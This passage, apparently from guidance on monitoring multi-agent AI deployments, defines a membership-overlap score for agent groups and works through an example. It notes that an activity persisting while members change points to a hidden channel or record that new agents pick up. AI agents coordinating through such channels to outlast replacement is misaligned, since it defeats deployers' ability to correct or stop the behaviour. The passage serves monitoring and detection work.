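$$\frac{|G_t \cap G_{t+1}|}{|G_t \cup G_{t+1}|}$$

which is 1 if nobody joins or leaves and 0 if everyone is new. When C leaves D and E for A and B, the largest group changes from {C, D, E} to {A, B, C}, and the overlap is only 0.2. A deployer should compare this figure with what the group is doing. If the same activity continues while its members change, replacing agents will probably not end it, and the deployer should look for the channel or record that new members are using. If activity falls when a few agents leave, the group probably depended on them.
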